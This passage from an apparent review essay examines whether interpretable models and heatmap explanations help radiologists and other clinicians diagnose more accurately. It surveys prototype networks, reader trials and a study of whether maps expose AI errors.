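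One way to do this for images is a prototype network, which compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021), which Rudin co-authored, adapted the idea to mammography. The model starts from a breast mass that a radiologist has already found. It classifies the edge of the mass, called the margin, as circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (spiky, which is a warning sign), and then estimates the probability of cancer.

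Layers of filters first turn the area around the mass into a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each described by 512 numbers. The model also stores 11 prototypes, which are single cells from training images: four from circumscribed masses, three from indistinct ones and four from spiculated ones. It compares every cell of the new image with every prototype by calculating the squared distance *d* between their lists of numbers, and converts the distance into a similarity score:

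$$s = \log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$$

Here *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, and a distance of 4 gives about 0.2. For each prototype, the model averages the nine highest similarities. A weighted sum of the 11 averages then gives a score for each type of margin, and a short formula combines these into a malignancy score:

$$m = -16\,c - 10\,i + 6\,p$$

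where *c*, *i* and *p* are the circumscribed, indistinct and spiculated scores. The probability of cancer is the sigmoid of (*m* − 155)/100. The table applies the formula to two masses with invented margin scores.

| | Circumscribed | Indistinct | Spiculated | Malignancy score | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass A | −10 | −5 | 20 | 330 | 85% |
| Mass B | 10 | −5 | −10 | −170 | 4% |

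The doctor sees the matching part of the new mass beside the training image that supplied the prototype, along with the similarity score. She also knows that the last step uses only the margin scores, so she can adjust for the patient's age herself. If she did that with an ordinary network, she would risk counting age twice, because the network could have inferred it from the density of the breast tissue, as Barnett and colleagues point out.

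Concept bottleneck models also make an intermediate step readable. They first predict named findings, then use only those findings to reach a diagnosis. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, note that users can correct wrong findings. The last step of IAIA-BL would allow a similar correction. Replacing mass A's margin scores with mass B's lowers the probability from 85% to 4%. The main drawback is that somebody has to label the findings in the training images, although newer methods generate the list of concepts automatically.

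### Accuracy and shortcuts

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. Her theory is that a limited dataset usually allows many models with nearly the same accuracy, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably readable. Most of the evidence for this comes from tables whose variables are meaningful, such as criminal records, rather than from images.

The mammography results are encouraging but imprecise. IAIA-BL classified margins with an AUC of 0.951, against 0.947 for an ordinary network. For malignancy it reached 0.84, against 0.87 for the ordinary network and 0.91 for radiologists, who had more information. The malignancy figures come from only 75 test images and have wide, overlapping margins of error, so the readable model may have lost no accuracy or quite a lot. The researchers also excluded 620 of the 1,136 masses in their data, those with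 obscured margins or margins of a rare, finely lobed type, although a hospital could not turn those patients away.

Making the model readable did not stop it from learning shortcuts, either. When Barnett and colleagues first tried a standard prototype network on mammograms, it scored well while relying on medically irrelevant parts of the image. A radiologist then marked the relevant parts of the margin on 30 images, and the researchers penalised prototypes for responding elsewhere. In the final model, 94% of the strongest responses fell within the lesion, compared with 45% for Grad-CAM maps of the ordinary network. The model uses these responses directly in its calculation, so they are better evidence of what it used than a separate heatmap. Still, each response draws on a wide area of the image, so one inside the lesion may partly reflect tissue outside it.

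Rudin suggests that regulators could ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would make companies report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. This seems more practical for imaging, where comparisons between black boxes and interpretable models are still scarce. It would also put some pressure on companies that profit from keeping their models secret.

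### What the network counts as similar

A doctor can follow most of a prototype network's calculation, but not the step that decides whether two image patches are similar. The network compares long lists of numbers, and patches with similar numbers need not look alike. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed this with ProtoPNet, the bird classifier that IAIA-BL builds on. When they added noise too faint for people to see, the network matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach and gave this match a higher similarity score than it had given the real head. It still named the right species.

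Their other experiment is more worrying for hospitals because it shows a failure that could happen without deliberate interference. They saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species as low-quality JPEG files. The trained network matched compressed test photographs sensibly, but the similarity scores dropped sharply for uncompressed versions that looked almost identical. The scores had come to depend partly on compression, and nothing in the display showed this. If most of the cancers in a training set came from a hospital with its own image format, a doctor might see a convincing match between two spiky margins when the score depended partly on the format. Hoffmann and colleagues consider such failures more serious in medical imaging, where people are less able to spot an absurd match than with birds. Training on altered images made the network more robust but less accurate.

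Baniecki and Biecek replaced a bird classifier's prototypes with patches from photographs of cars, and it still identified bird species with 85% accuracy. This shows that a network can classify well with matches that make no sense to a person, though the swap was deliberate, so it doesn't show that ordinary prototypes are often misleading. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) finds prototypes that resemble the new image an average of 17% more closely than those of the best earlier method. But that figure comes from software that approximates human judgement, and nobody asked people whether the matches looked right.

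Ghassemi and colleagues' objection to heatmaps therefore applies to prototypes as well, because the doctor still has to guess what made the patches match. But IAIA-BL also gives her a margin label such as "spiculated", which is a more definite claim about the patient that she can check against the mammogram. The model's margin labels agreed with a radiologist's better than radiologists in earlier studies had agreed with one another (0.74 against 0.48 to 0.65, on a scale that corrects for chance).

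Even a correct label may not change what the radiologist does. Radiologists recommend a biopsy for any lesion with more than a 2% chance of being cancer, so both masses in the table would need one. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the probability of cancer from 5% to 95% would not alter the patient's management. They conclude that doctors need the model's reasoning rather than a probability alone, but a radiologist who has already seen a spiky margin may gain little from a label that confirms it. Barnett and colleagues did not test whether the system improves radiologists' accuracy, and left a reader study that could measure this to future work.

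### The five assumptions in "Beyond Explainable AI"

Afroogh and colleagues' paper has 49 authors, including Ghassemi. They want to stop offering after-the-fact explanations to users such as doctors, while keeping the same tools for developers. They attribute five false assumptions to the field:

1. Explanations of the algorithm are always necessary for trust, or at least beneficial.
2. AI systems reason in much the same way as people.
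3. People and AI systems form knowledge largely by computing over data.
4. AI systems can form reliable knowledge without continuing feedback from experts.
5. Explanations lead users to trust a system to the right degree.

The fifth matters most to clinicians, since the case for heatmaps depends on doctors accepting right advice more readily than wrong advice. It is also the easiest to test in a reader study. The second is what a doctor assumes when she takes a red patch to mark the opacity she noticed herself. The first is about trust, which can rise without decisions improving but may still affect whether doctors use a system at all. Holm cites research in which clinicians said they needed an explanation to justify acting on AI output. The third and fourth have little effect on how a doctor reads a film, although rejecting the fourth gives experts a reason to keep supervising a system after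 a hospital installs it.

The paper also turns Rudin's point about complete explanations into a paradox, in which an explanation of a black box must either be unnecessary or misrepresent the model. This treats faithfulness as all or nothing. A map that correctly shows a model relying on a hospital marker gives a doctor good reason to doubt the model's advice, even though it leaves out nearly everything else about the network. Holm reports a similar reply from defenders of explanations, who point out that the ideal gas law simplifies real gases but still helps people understand them.

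Afroogh and colleagues propose replacing explanations with a system in which experts test and certify AI systems. Other people could then rely on the experts, as patients take prescriptions without understanding the pharmacology. This may work for patients, but a radiologist is herself the expert, and she has to read the film to verify a flag on it. The paper also suggests prompting users to ask why a recommendation might be wrong, which could make her examine the film more carefully but wouldn't show her where to look.

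## Do heatmaps make clinicians more accurate than the AI's answer alone?

To isolate the effect of a heatmap, a study has to compare AI advice with a map against the same advice without one. Many studies compare advice and a map with no AI instead. With *A* as the doctors' accuracy, that comparison adds up two effects:

$$A_{\text{advice+map}} - A_{\text{none}} = (A_{\text{advice}} - A_{\text{none}}) + (A_{\text{advice+map}} - A_{\text{advice}})$$

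In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues tested 35 neurosurgeons on grading brain tumours. The neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer, and 88.5% with the answer and a heatmap. The answer therefore contributed 5.2 percentage points of the 6.0-point gain, and the heatmap contributed 0.8. If the researchers hadn't tested the answer without the heatmap, they could have reported the full six points as a gain from "explainable AI".

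The Radiological Society of North America's *AI improves lung cancer detection* describes a study in which readers looked at chest X-rays first with no AI, and later with the AI's finding and a coloured map of likely nodules. The researchers wanted to know how the AI's accuracy affects its users. According to AuntMinnie's *AI improves lung cancer detection on chest radiographs*, readers reached an AUC of 0.82 with a more accurate AI and 0.75 with a less accurate one. The design suits that question, but it can't show whether the maps contributed anything, because readers never saw the AI's finding without one.

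### Three radiologists and 912 CT images

One of the most striking results in favour of heatmaps has the same gap. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists judged 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. The maps also overlapped well with radiologists' outlines of the tumours, averaging 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

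The radiologists had already seen every image, though, by the time the maps appeared. They may have remembered some of the images, and they had just practiced on 912 of them. Familiarity would also make them faster. Researchers usually limit these effects by leaving several weeks between the two readings and having half the readers start with the maps. Nady and colleagues describe neither precaution.

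They also don't describe a test in which radiologists saw the AI's answer without a map. Their best models scored between 99.5% and 99.9% on test images, so a radiologist who simply copied the AI would have done about as well as these three did with the maps. Hiding the answer wouldn't necessarily prevent copying, because a map can reveal it. If the software puts a bright patch on a nodule in the cancer images and shows nothing similar in the others, the radiologist can work out what the AI concluded.

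The 912 images also came from only 24 patients, with 38 images each. An accuracy of 96.7% means about 30 mistakes, fewer than the number of images from one patient. In principle, a radiologist could have made the whole improvement by changing her mind about a single patient.

### Factory workers and radiologists

The best evidence for heatmaps comes from two randomised experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). All participants saw a score from 0 to 100, where anything below 90 meant that the AI suspected a problem. About half, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap. Both groups saw the same scores, so the comparison isolates the effect of the heatmap.

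In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected pictures of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. In the second, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which had at least one. Because problems were rare in both sets, the researchers used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on images with a problem and the accuracy on images without one.

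| | Boards, score only | Boards, score and map | X-rays, score only | X-rays, score and map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right AI answers followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI answers overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers improved on every measure, and 73% of those with maps did better than the AI alone. Both groups took about five seconds per board. But their task was unusually well suited to heatmaps. The maps highlighted places where a board differed from a faultless one, and every worker had a picture of a faultless board, so they could quickly check whether a marked component was missing or wrong. A radiologist has no picture of the same chest without the lesion, unless the patient has had an earlier X-ray.

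The radiologists, by contrast, found the same share of lesions with and without maps, so their whole gain came from the 43 clear films. Their balanced accuracy implies that they judged about 68% of these correctly with the score alone and 77% with the map, or about four fewer false alarms per radiologist. That would spare some healthy patients a CT scan, but people often hope that maps will help doctors spot lesions they had missed.

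Most of the gain seems to have come from radiologists agreeing with the AI more often. The AI's reported performance implies that it was wrong on 5 of the 50 films, missing two with lesions and raising three false alarms. Radiologists with maps overruled fewer of these mistakes than radiologists without them, but they also rejected fewer of the 45 correct answers. On average, they judged about 40 films correctly with maps and 35 without. Copying the AI would have given 45 correct answers but missed two of the seven films with lesions, while the radiologists missed fewer than one on average.

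The gain of 4.7 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 8 points, so chance differences between the two groups of radiologists are unlikely to explain it. However, that interval doesn't cover differences between films. All the radiologists read the same 50, and another set with other lesions and other AI mistakes might have given a larger gain or none. The score may also have been hard to interpret, since 85 out of 100 counted as a warning. The map may have helped partly by making the AI's conclusion clear, which a plain label such as "lesion suspected" might have done too.

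Senoner and colleagues compare their results with an earlier 1.5-point gain from explanations, apparently the one for the standard model in the *JAMA* trial. They suggest that the gain was smaller because participants in that experiment also saw deliberately biased models, which may have made them trust the AI less. This is plausible, but so is the simpler explanation that the effect differs between tasks.

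### Arrows on correct advice

Some researchers think that maps mainly help doctors who are not specialists in the task. The usual evidence is an experiment reported in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023). The participants were 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have little formal training in doing so. Each participant reviewed eight patients' films with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. On half the films, arrows pointed to the abnormality.

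A senior radiologist, not an AI, wrote the advice and placed the arrows, though the researchers told about half the participants that the advice came from an AI and the rest that it came from a human radiologist. So the experiment tests something like a perfect heatmap, one that marks a small area and always marks the right one, rather than an actual saliency method.

The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = 0.120). A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the arrows had no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The non-radiologists' result is just below that threshold and the radiologists' is somewhat above it, which is not good evidence that the arrows affected the two groups differently. The gains differed by only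 2.3 points, and the main statistical model did not test whether the effect of the arrows depended on expertise. Radiologists also had less room to improve, and the arrows seemed to help them too on the hardest film.

In the same model, arrows multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.3 when participants believed the advice came from a human radiologist, but by only about 1.3 when they believed it came from an AI. The smaller estimate is the relevant one for AI advice, though the difference between the two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.139).

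Since the advice was always right, Gaube and colleagues counted every agreement with it as a correct diagnosis. Marks that made physicians agree with anything at all would have scored just as well. The researchers chose this design deliberately, to study an ideal case, and they expect that their participants would have followed wrong advice too, as participants in their previous experiment often did. I would therefore read the result as a rough guide to how much a perfect mark can add to perfect advice, which was a few percentage points on these six films. (The researchers had to leave out the other two, one because it was normal and one because of a technical fault.)

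### Neurosurgeons and sonographers

The neurosurgeons had to distinguish glioblastoma, the most aggressive kind of glioma, from lower-grade gliomas. For each of 25 MRI scans, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, answered again, saw the heatmap and answered a third time. The researchers made the heatmaps with SmoothGrad because it was the most faithful of the 16 methods they had tested on this network. The experiment is therefore a fairly direct test of whether faithful maps help, although the same group had judged none of the 16 methods good enough for clinical use.

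The AI's answer led the neurosurgeons to change 44 of 759 decisions, 36 of them for the better. The map led them to change 13 more, 9 for the better and 4 for the worse. After seeing it, they accepted 616 of the AI's 670 correct answers, up from 612, and rejected 43 of its 89 wrong answers, up from 42. The gain in average accuracy was not significant (p = 0.35).

The order of events probably made the maps look less helpful here, whereas it probably made them look more helpful in the lung CT study. The neurosurgeons had already answered twice before they saw the map, and people tend to stick to an answer they have given, which psychologists call anchoring. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate anchoring from the effect of the map. A doctor who saw the AI's answer and the map together might have made more use of the map.

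There are also signs that the maps were of little use for this task. A glioma is often easy to see, and the hard part is grading it. One neurosurgeon wondered whether a marked area was dead tissue in the middle of the tumour, but couldn't understand why a larger area of dead tissue elsewhere wasn't marked. About two thirds of the participants wanted a map for fewer than three scans in ten, while a fifth wanted one for more than seven in ten. Participants were more likely to want a map when the AI disagreed with them.

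*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, reports a similar average result from the University of Oxford. Nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician estimated fetal age from ultrasound images, in three stages of 65 images each. Their average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days with the estimate and an explanation. The explanations combined heatmaps with similar images from the training data, so they offered more than an ordinary saliency map.

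The last improvement was not significant (p = 0.6), but ten people are too few to rule out a useful effect. Applying the researchers' method of analysis to the spread of the results gives a 95% confidence interval from about 4 days worse to about 6.5 days better. The study is much stronger evidence that the explanations affected people differently. Some participants made larger errors with explanations than with the estimate alone. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with it every time at both stages, so the explanations could not make any difference for them.

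Participants who said the explanations had helped them were generally right (their ratings correlated with their change in error at −0.74), but they could say so only after using them. Age, clinical experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit, so a hospital would have no obvious way to choose the right users in advance. The study had only ten participants, so some of these differences are bound to be noise, and a larger study might find a predictor.

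In *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces*, Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists the output of an AI for lung nodules and masses through several interfaces. The choice of interface affected the radiologists' performance, but their preferences did not match their performance. A department that let its radiologists vote on whether to display heatmaps might therefore pick the less accurate option. Kayser and colleagues found no overall difference in accuracy between advice with heatmaps and advice alone.

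### What the systematic review counts

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. About two thirds of the studies had ten clinicians or fewer. Of the 34 that explicitly measured decisions or accuracy, 23 reported a positive effect.

That count mixes the two comparisons from the start of this section, because the review accepts a baseline of either no explanation or no AI. It lists the glioma study among the positive results, citing the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, although Ud Din and colleagues correctly note elsewhere that the heatmap added no significant improvement to the AI's answer. It is unclear how many of the other 22 positive results would remain positive if compared with the AI's answer alone.

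The reviewers rated eight studies as having a low risk of bias, which required a sound design and at least 20 participants. Only two of these provide much evidence on whether adding a map makes diagnosis with AI advice more accurate. One is the glioma study. In the other, by Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 28 clinicians received increasingly detailed explanations of an AI's advice on breast cancer, including maps of the tumour's location. The clinicians were less accurate with the detailed explanations than with the simplest version of the advice.

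In a third low-risk study, set in a working emergency department during the COVID-19 pandemic, Carlile and colleagues gave 45 physicians an AI's reading of chest X-rays with Grad-CAM maps. The physicians did not change their diagnoses. The study can't separate the effect of the map from that of the advice, but if the two together changed nothing, the map probably didn't help much. The other five studies mostly measured what participants understood or liked. In one, 97 clinicians gave Grad-CAM good ratings, but the study did not measure any effect on diagnosis. The largest compared several kinds of explanation, but its 118 participants were not medical experts.

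Ud Din and colleagues conclude that heatmaps often improve clinicians' opinion of an AI system but rarely their accuracy, particularly in well-controlled studies. This fits the glioma and breast cancer results, but the 51 studies in the review don't include important evidence on the other side, the experiments by Senoner and colleagues and by Gaube and colleagues. The search may have missed them because it used terms such as "surveys" and "questionnaires", which an experiment on diagnostic accuracy need not mention. The review also excluded hand-drawn explanations, such as Gaube and colleagues' arrows. Ud Din and colleagues could not combine the results statistically because the tasks and measurements differed too much.

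### Tasks, users and the accuracy of the AI

The type of task best explains the mixed results, though this conclusion is tentative because there are so few good studies. Maps helped most when the user had to find something small and could easily check it once found, such as a missing component on a circuit board. They added little to grading a tumour, where the doctor can usually see the tumour already, or to estimating the age of a fetus, where the answer depends on many features at once. Finding lung lesions falls in between, because a map can show where to look but the reader still has to decide whether the spot is a nodule or a blood vessel.

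The evidence that less expert readers gain more from heatmaps is mixed. Gaube and colleagues' non-radiologists gained somewhat more than the radiologists, but Senoner and colleagues found a clear gain among radiologists with an average of 13.5 years of experience. In the circuit-board task, amateurs recruited online gained 6.3 points from the maps, slightly less than the 7.7 points factory workers gained. The Oxford sonographers, who had no training in estimating age by eye from an image, did not clearly gain. Expertise probably matters, since a reader who misses nothing has nothing to gain from a map, but job title seems to be a poor measure of how much a reader misses on a given task.

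The accuracy of the AI matters because a map can make people more inclined to agree with it. Suppose that a map raises the share of right advice that readers accept by *g* percentage points and lowers the share of wrong advice that they reject by *h* points. If a fraction *a* of the advice is right, their accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = a\,g - (1-a)\,h$$

For the radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' study, *g* was 9.7 and *h* was 6.9. The table shows what would happen if they reacted the same way to AI systems of different accuracy.

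| Share of advice that is right | Change in readers' accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100% | +9.7 |
| 90% (as in the experiment) | +8.0 |
| 70% | +4.7 |
| 50% | +1.4 |
| 40% | −0.3 |

These figures are the percentage of films judged correctly, which is why the gain at 90% is larger than the 4.7 points in balanced accuracy. Real readers would probably react differently to an AI that was often wrong, so the lower rows are only illustrative, but they show why a study with very accurate advice is likely to favour maps. The advice was always right in Gaube and colleagues' experiment, right on about 90% of films in Senoner and colleagues' X-ray experiment, and nearly always right in the lung CT study. Kayser and colleagues, who found no overall difference, used advice that was right 70% of the time. But the glioma study, in which the AI was right on 88% of scans, shows that high accuracy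 is not enough.

The formula also gives every mistake the same weight. If a map prevents four false alarms but causes one missed cancer, the reader's accuracy goes up, but most patients would still want to know about the missed cancer.

### A trial that could settle the matter

A better trial would randomly assign readers to the AI's answer alone or to the same answer with a map, and would state the answer in plain words so that readers don't need the map to interpret it. A third group would see a sham map, such as one made for another patient's film. One reason to include this group is that, in Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the hotel review experiment, people did better even when the highlighted words were random. If a sham map helped as much as a real one, the benefit would come from readers looking at the film again.

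Such a trial would also need many more readers than most existing studies. Judging by the spread among Senoner and colleagues' radiologists, it would need roughly 360 readers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two percentage points. It could use fewer if every reader worked under each condition, in varied order and with several weeks between sessions. The films should come from many patients at several hospitals, and the AI's advice should be wrong often enough to measure how readers respond to its errors. The analysis should account for differences between films as well as between readers, and test directly whether specialists and non-specialists respond differently.

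The researchers should first test the maps for faithfulness on the network and kind of film the study will use. Otherwise, a null result would not settle the old argument over whether the fault lies with the particular method or with heatmaps in general. They should also include at least one task where the hard part is finding the abnormality and one where it is interpreting it.

Even a trial like this would measure only what readers answer on a screen. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that measured whether explanations improved patients' health, and none that followed clinicians over time. Doctors who find a map helpful in their first week might ignore it by the sixth month, or learn when to distrust it. To find out, researchers would have to switch the maps on in some hospitals and off in others, keep the AI advice the same in all, and count missed diagnoses and unnecessary follow-up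 tests for a year or more.

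## Can users catch an AI's mistakes by looking at its heatmap?

Even if heatmaps rarely raise clinicians' accuracy, they could still be a safeguard by exposing the AI's mistakes. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave clinicians AI models with a deliberate fault and heatmaps that showed the fault.

### A trial with deliberately biased models

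The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 US states. Each read nine vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure. They saw the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause. Two vignettes had no AI input, to provide a baseline. Six included an AI model's estimates, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. The last included advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heatmaps with the AI's estimates and 231 to see the estimates alone.

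In the study described in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, each participant saw a model with one of three biases. One model always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. Another did the same for heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each model gave standard estimates for the other two diagnoses. A biased estimate could still be right by chance, since some 85-year-olds do have pneumonia.

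The researchers made the maps for the pneumonia bias by training a network to predict age and presenting it to clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. An example map in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* highlights the collarbones, the other chest bones and the spine, where low bone density is a sign of age. The patient didn't have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the fault to be obvious and expected participants to notice it.

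| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with maps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with maps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the difference was not significant. The biased advice lowered accuracy mostly because clinicians relied on it too much and diagnosed diseases that the patients didn't have. The maps did little to reduce this over-reliance.

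The maps added 1.5 points with the standard model, where they had no fault to reveal, and nearly the same with the biased models, though neither estimate is precise. If clinicians had used the maps to recognise bad advice, the maps should have helped much more with the biased models.

### Why the clinicians did not recover

Jabbour said the maps had "seemingly no effect" on over-reliance, which is a little stronger than the figures allow. The confidence interval for the 2.3-point difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps could have undone nearly two thirds of the damage or added to it. But the trial does rule out a full recovery, because even the most favourable end of the interval leaves clinicians who saw the maps 4.9 points below their baseline without AI.

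One possible reason is that clinicians know little about how AI fails. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 66.7% of the participants were unaware that a model could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, and only 31.6% had used decision-support tools. Someone who has never heard of shortcuts might take a brightly coloured spine for a software quirk. The trial had no trained group, so it can't show whether training would have helped.

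A pilot experiment in mammography suggests that familiarity with AI is not enough for radiologists to catch its mistakes. The radiologists in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* consulted the heatmap frequently, often before they looked at the AI's suggestion. They were wrong 72% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, and right 78% of the time when it was right. Their errors did not differ significantly between the experimental groups or with their experience of AI tools. However, radiologists can use a tool often without learning how it goes wrong.

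The maps may also have been hard to interpret. Jabbour argues that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means. A clinician can't tell from a coloured spine that the model is estimating age, but she can still doubt the advice because pneumonia is not in the spine. Radiologists might have found the maps easier to read than the trial's participants did.

Radiologists can find even a sound model's maps strange. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a study of suspicious breast findings, the heatmaps mainly marked the border between the tumour and the surrounding tissue. The radiologists, who concentrated on the lesion itself, found this unintuitive, and the heatmap alone did not improve their accuracy. Adding the AI's degree of certainty to the heatmap improved accuracy by 2.8%. The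 study was tiny (its correlations imply four readers), but it suggests a problem with treating odd-looking maps as a warning. If a model's maps often look odd when its advice is right, doctors will reasonably learn to ignore this.

Because the trial was an online survey, it is hard to say whether clinicians would do better or worse at work. Time pressure will probably make automation bias worse, according to an editorial quoted by AuntMinnieEurope. But a doctor on a ward can examine the patient again, ask a colleague or order another test before acting on the AI's estimate.

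### Whether wrong flags have suspicious maps

Jabbour and colleagues made sure that the biased models' maps looked wrong. An ordinary classifier's mistakes may come with sensible maps, in which case training doctors to read the maps would not help them find the mistakes. In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues published the largest test of this so far. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on NIH X-rays, then tested both on 25,554 films from three sites: the NIH, Stanford Hospital and a pair of hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions, one for each finding on each film. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models flagged were wrong, depending on the model and the site.

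The researchers scored each map by its anatomical enrichment, or how strongly attribution favours the chest over the rest of the film. They then calculated an error-detection score, which is the chance that a random right flag has higher enrichment than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. Suppose three right flags have enrichments of 1.6, 1.5 and 1.3, and two wrong flags have 1.55 and 1.2. The right flag is higher in four of the six pairs, so the score is 4/6, or about 0.67. The score is an AUC, so 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score below 0.5 means wrong flags tend to have higher enrichment.

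For comparison, Chapagai and colleagues tested the model's own confidence. They measured it by the margin

$$m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

where *p* is the model's probability and *t* is the threshold for a flag. With a threshold of 0.3, a probability of 0.6 gives a margin of about 1.25, and a probability of 0.31 gives one of about 0.05. The table shows the results for the convolutional network.

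| Site | Share of flags that were wrong | Error detection by enrichment | Error detection by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, where the network was trained | 64% | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 47% | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 57% | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Enrichment was no better than chance at the first two sites. It was moderately informative in Hanoi, but confidence still did better there. For the transformer, enrichment scored between 0.522 and 0.536 at every site. The transformer's LIME and SHAP maps did no better than its Grad-CAM maps.

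Wrong flags had maps about as anatomically plausible as correct ones. The convolutional network's median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site for both correct and wrong flags, and fewer than 3% of its flags had a map that highlighted the rest of the film more than the chest. A doctor who doubted only the flags with such maps would rarely doubt any, although about half of the flags were wrong. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that this evidence lies in the chest, as it does for a true alarm.

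Maps might still reveal errors that confidence doesn't. To test this, the researchers built an error detector from the margin and a second measure of uncertainty, how much the probability changed when the software flipped the film left to right. They fitted the detector on NIH patients with and without enrichment. Including enrichment changed the error-detection score for flags by between −0.023 and +0.005. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the results rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 for either model at any site.

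Confidence is better than enrichment at separating correct flags from wrong ones, and the difference is large enough to matter in practice. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. The error rate fell to 42.1% in the half with the highest confidence, but only to 50.3% in the half with the highest enrichment. At the NIH, the half with the highest enrichment had a slightly higher error rate than the full set of flags.

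### Why the same map means different things at two hospitals

The biggest drop, −0.023, occurred when the convolutional network's error detector moved from the NIH films to the Hanoi films. Among NIH flags of similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. It got worse in Hanoi because flags with more concentrated maps were more likely to be right there. Refitting the detector on Hanoi films corrected the direction of this association but still brought no clear improvement.

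Chapagai and colleagues think much of the reversal came from differences in which findings the network flagged and how often it was wrong about each. For example, suppose every flag for an enlarged heart has an enrichment of 1.6 and every flag for a thickened lung lining has an enrichment of 1.4.

| | Enlarged heart | Thickened lung lining | Error detection by enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 30 right, 70 wrong | 50 right, 50 wrong | 0.40 |
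| Hospital B | 70 right, 30 wrong | 30 right, 70 wrong | 0.70 |

Enrichment never varies within a finding, so it can't distinguish right flags from wrong ones for either finding. Yet when the two findings are pooled, high enrichment seems to be a bad sign at hospital A and a good one at hospital B. The real data follow a similar pattern. The convolutional network's median score within a single finding was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, both close to chance. A radiologist who knew how a map for each finding should look would avoid being misled by the mix of findings, but judging by these figures, the map would give her little help in telling right flags from wrong ones.

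Differences in labelling may also have contributed. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some flags that counted as wrong were probably real findings that the labels had missed. The heatmaps for those flags would look convincing, which would make enrichment seem less useful than it is. The Stanford and Hanoi labels came from panels of radiologists and have less of this problem.

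Heatmaps that explain only a model's flags can't help users find disease the model fails to flag, and some of the study's worst errors were misses of this kind. With thresholds set at the NIH, the convolutional network flagged fluid in the lungs on about 1 of the 121 Stanford films that showed it. It still ranked those films fairly well, so the remedy was to reset the threshold using local cases. Maps of unflagged findings contained some information, since the evidence tended to be more concentrated for missed findings than for correct negatives. But the model's confidence already captured most of this information, and enrichment added a worthwhile amount only after the researchers refitted the detector with labelled films from the new hospital.

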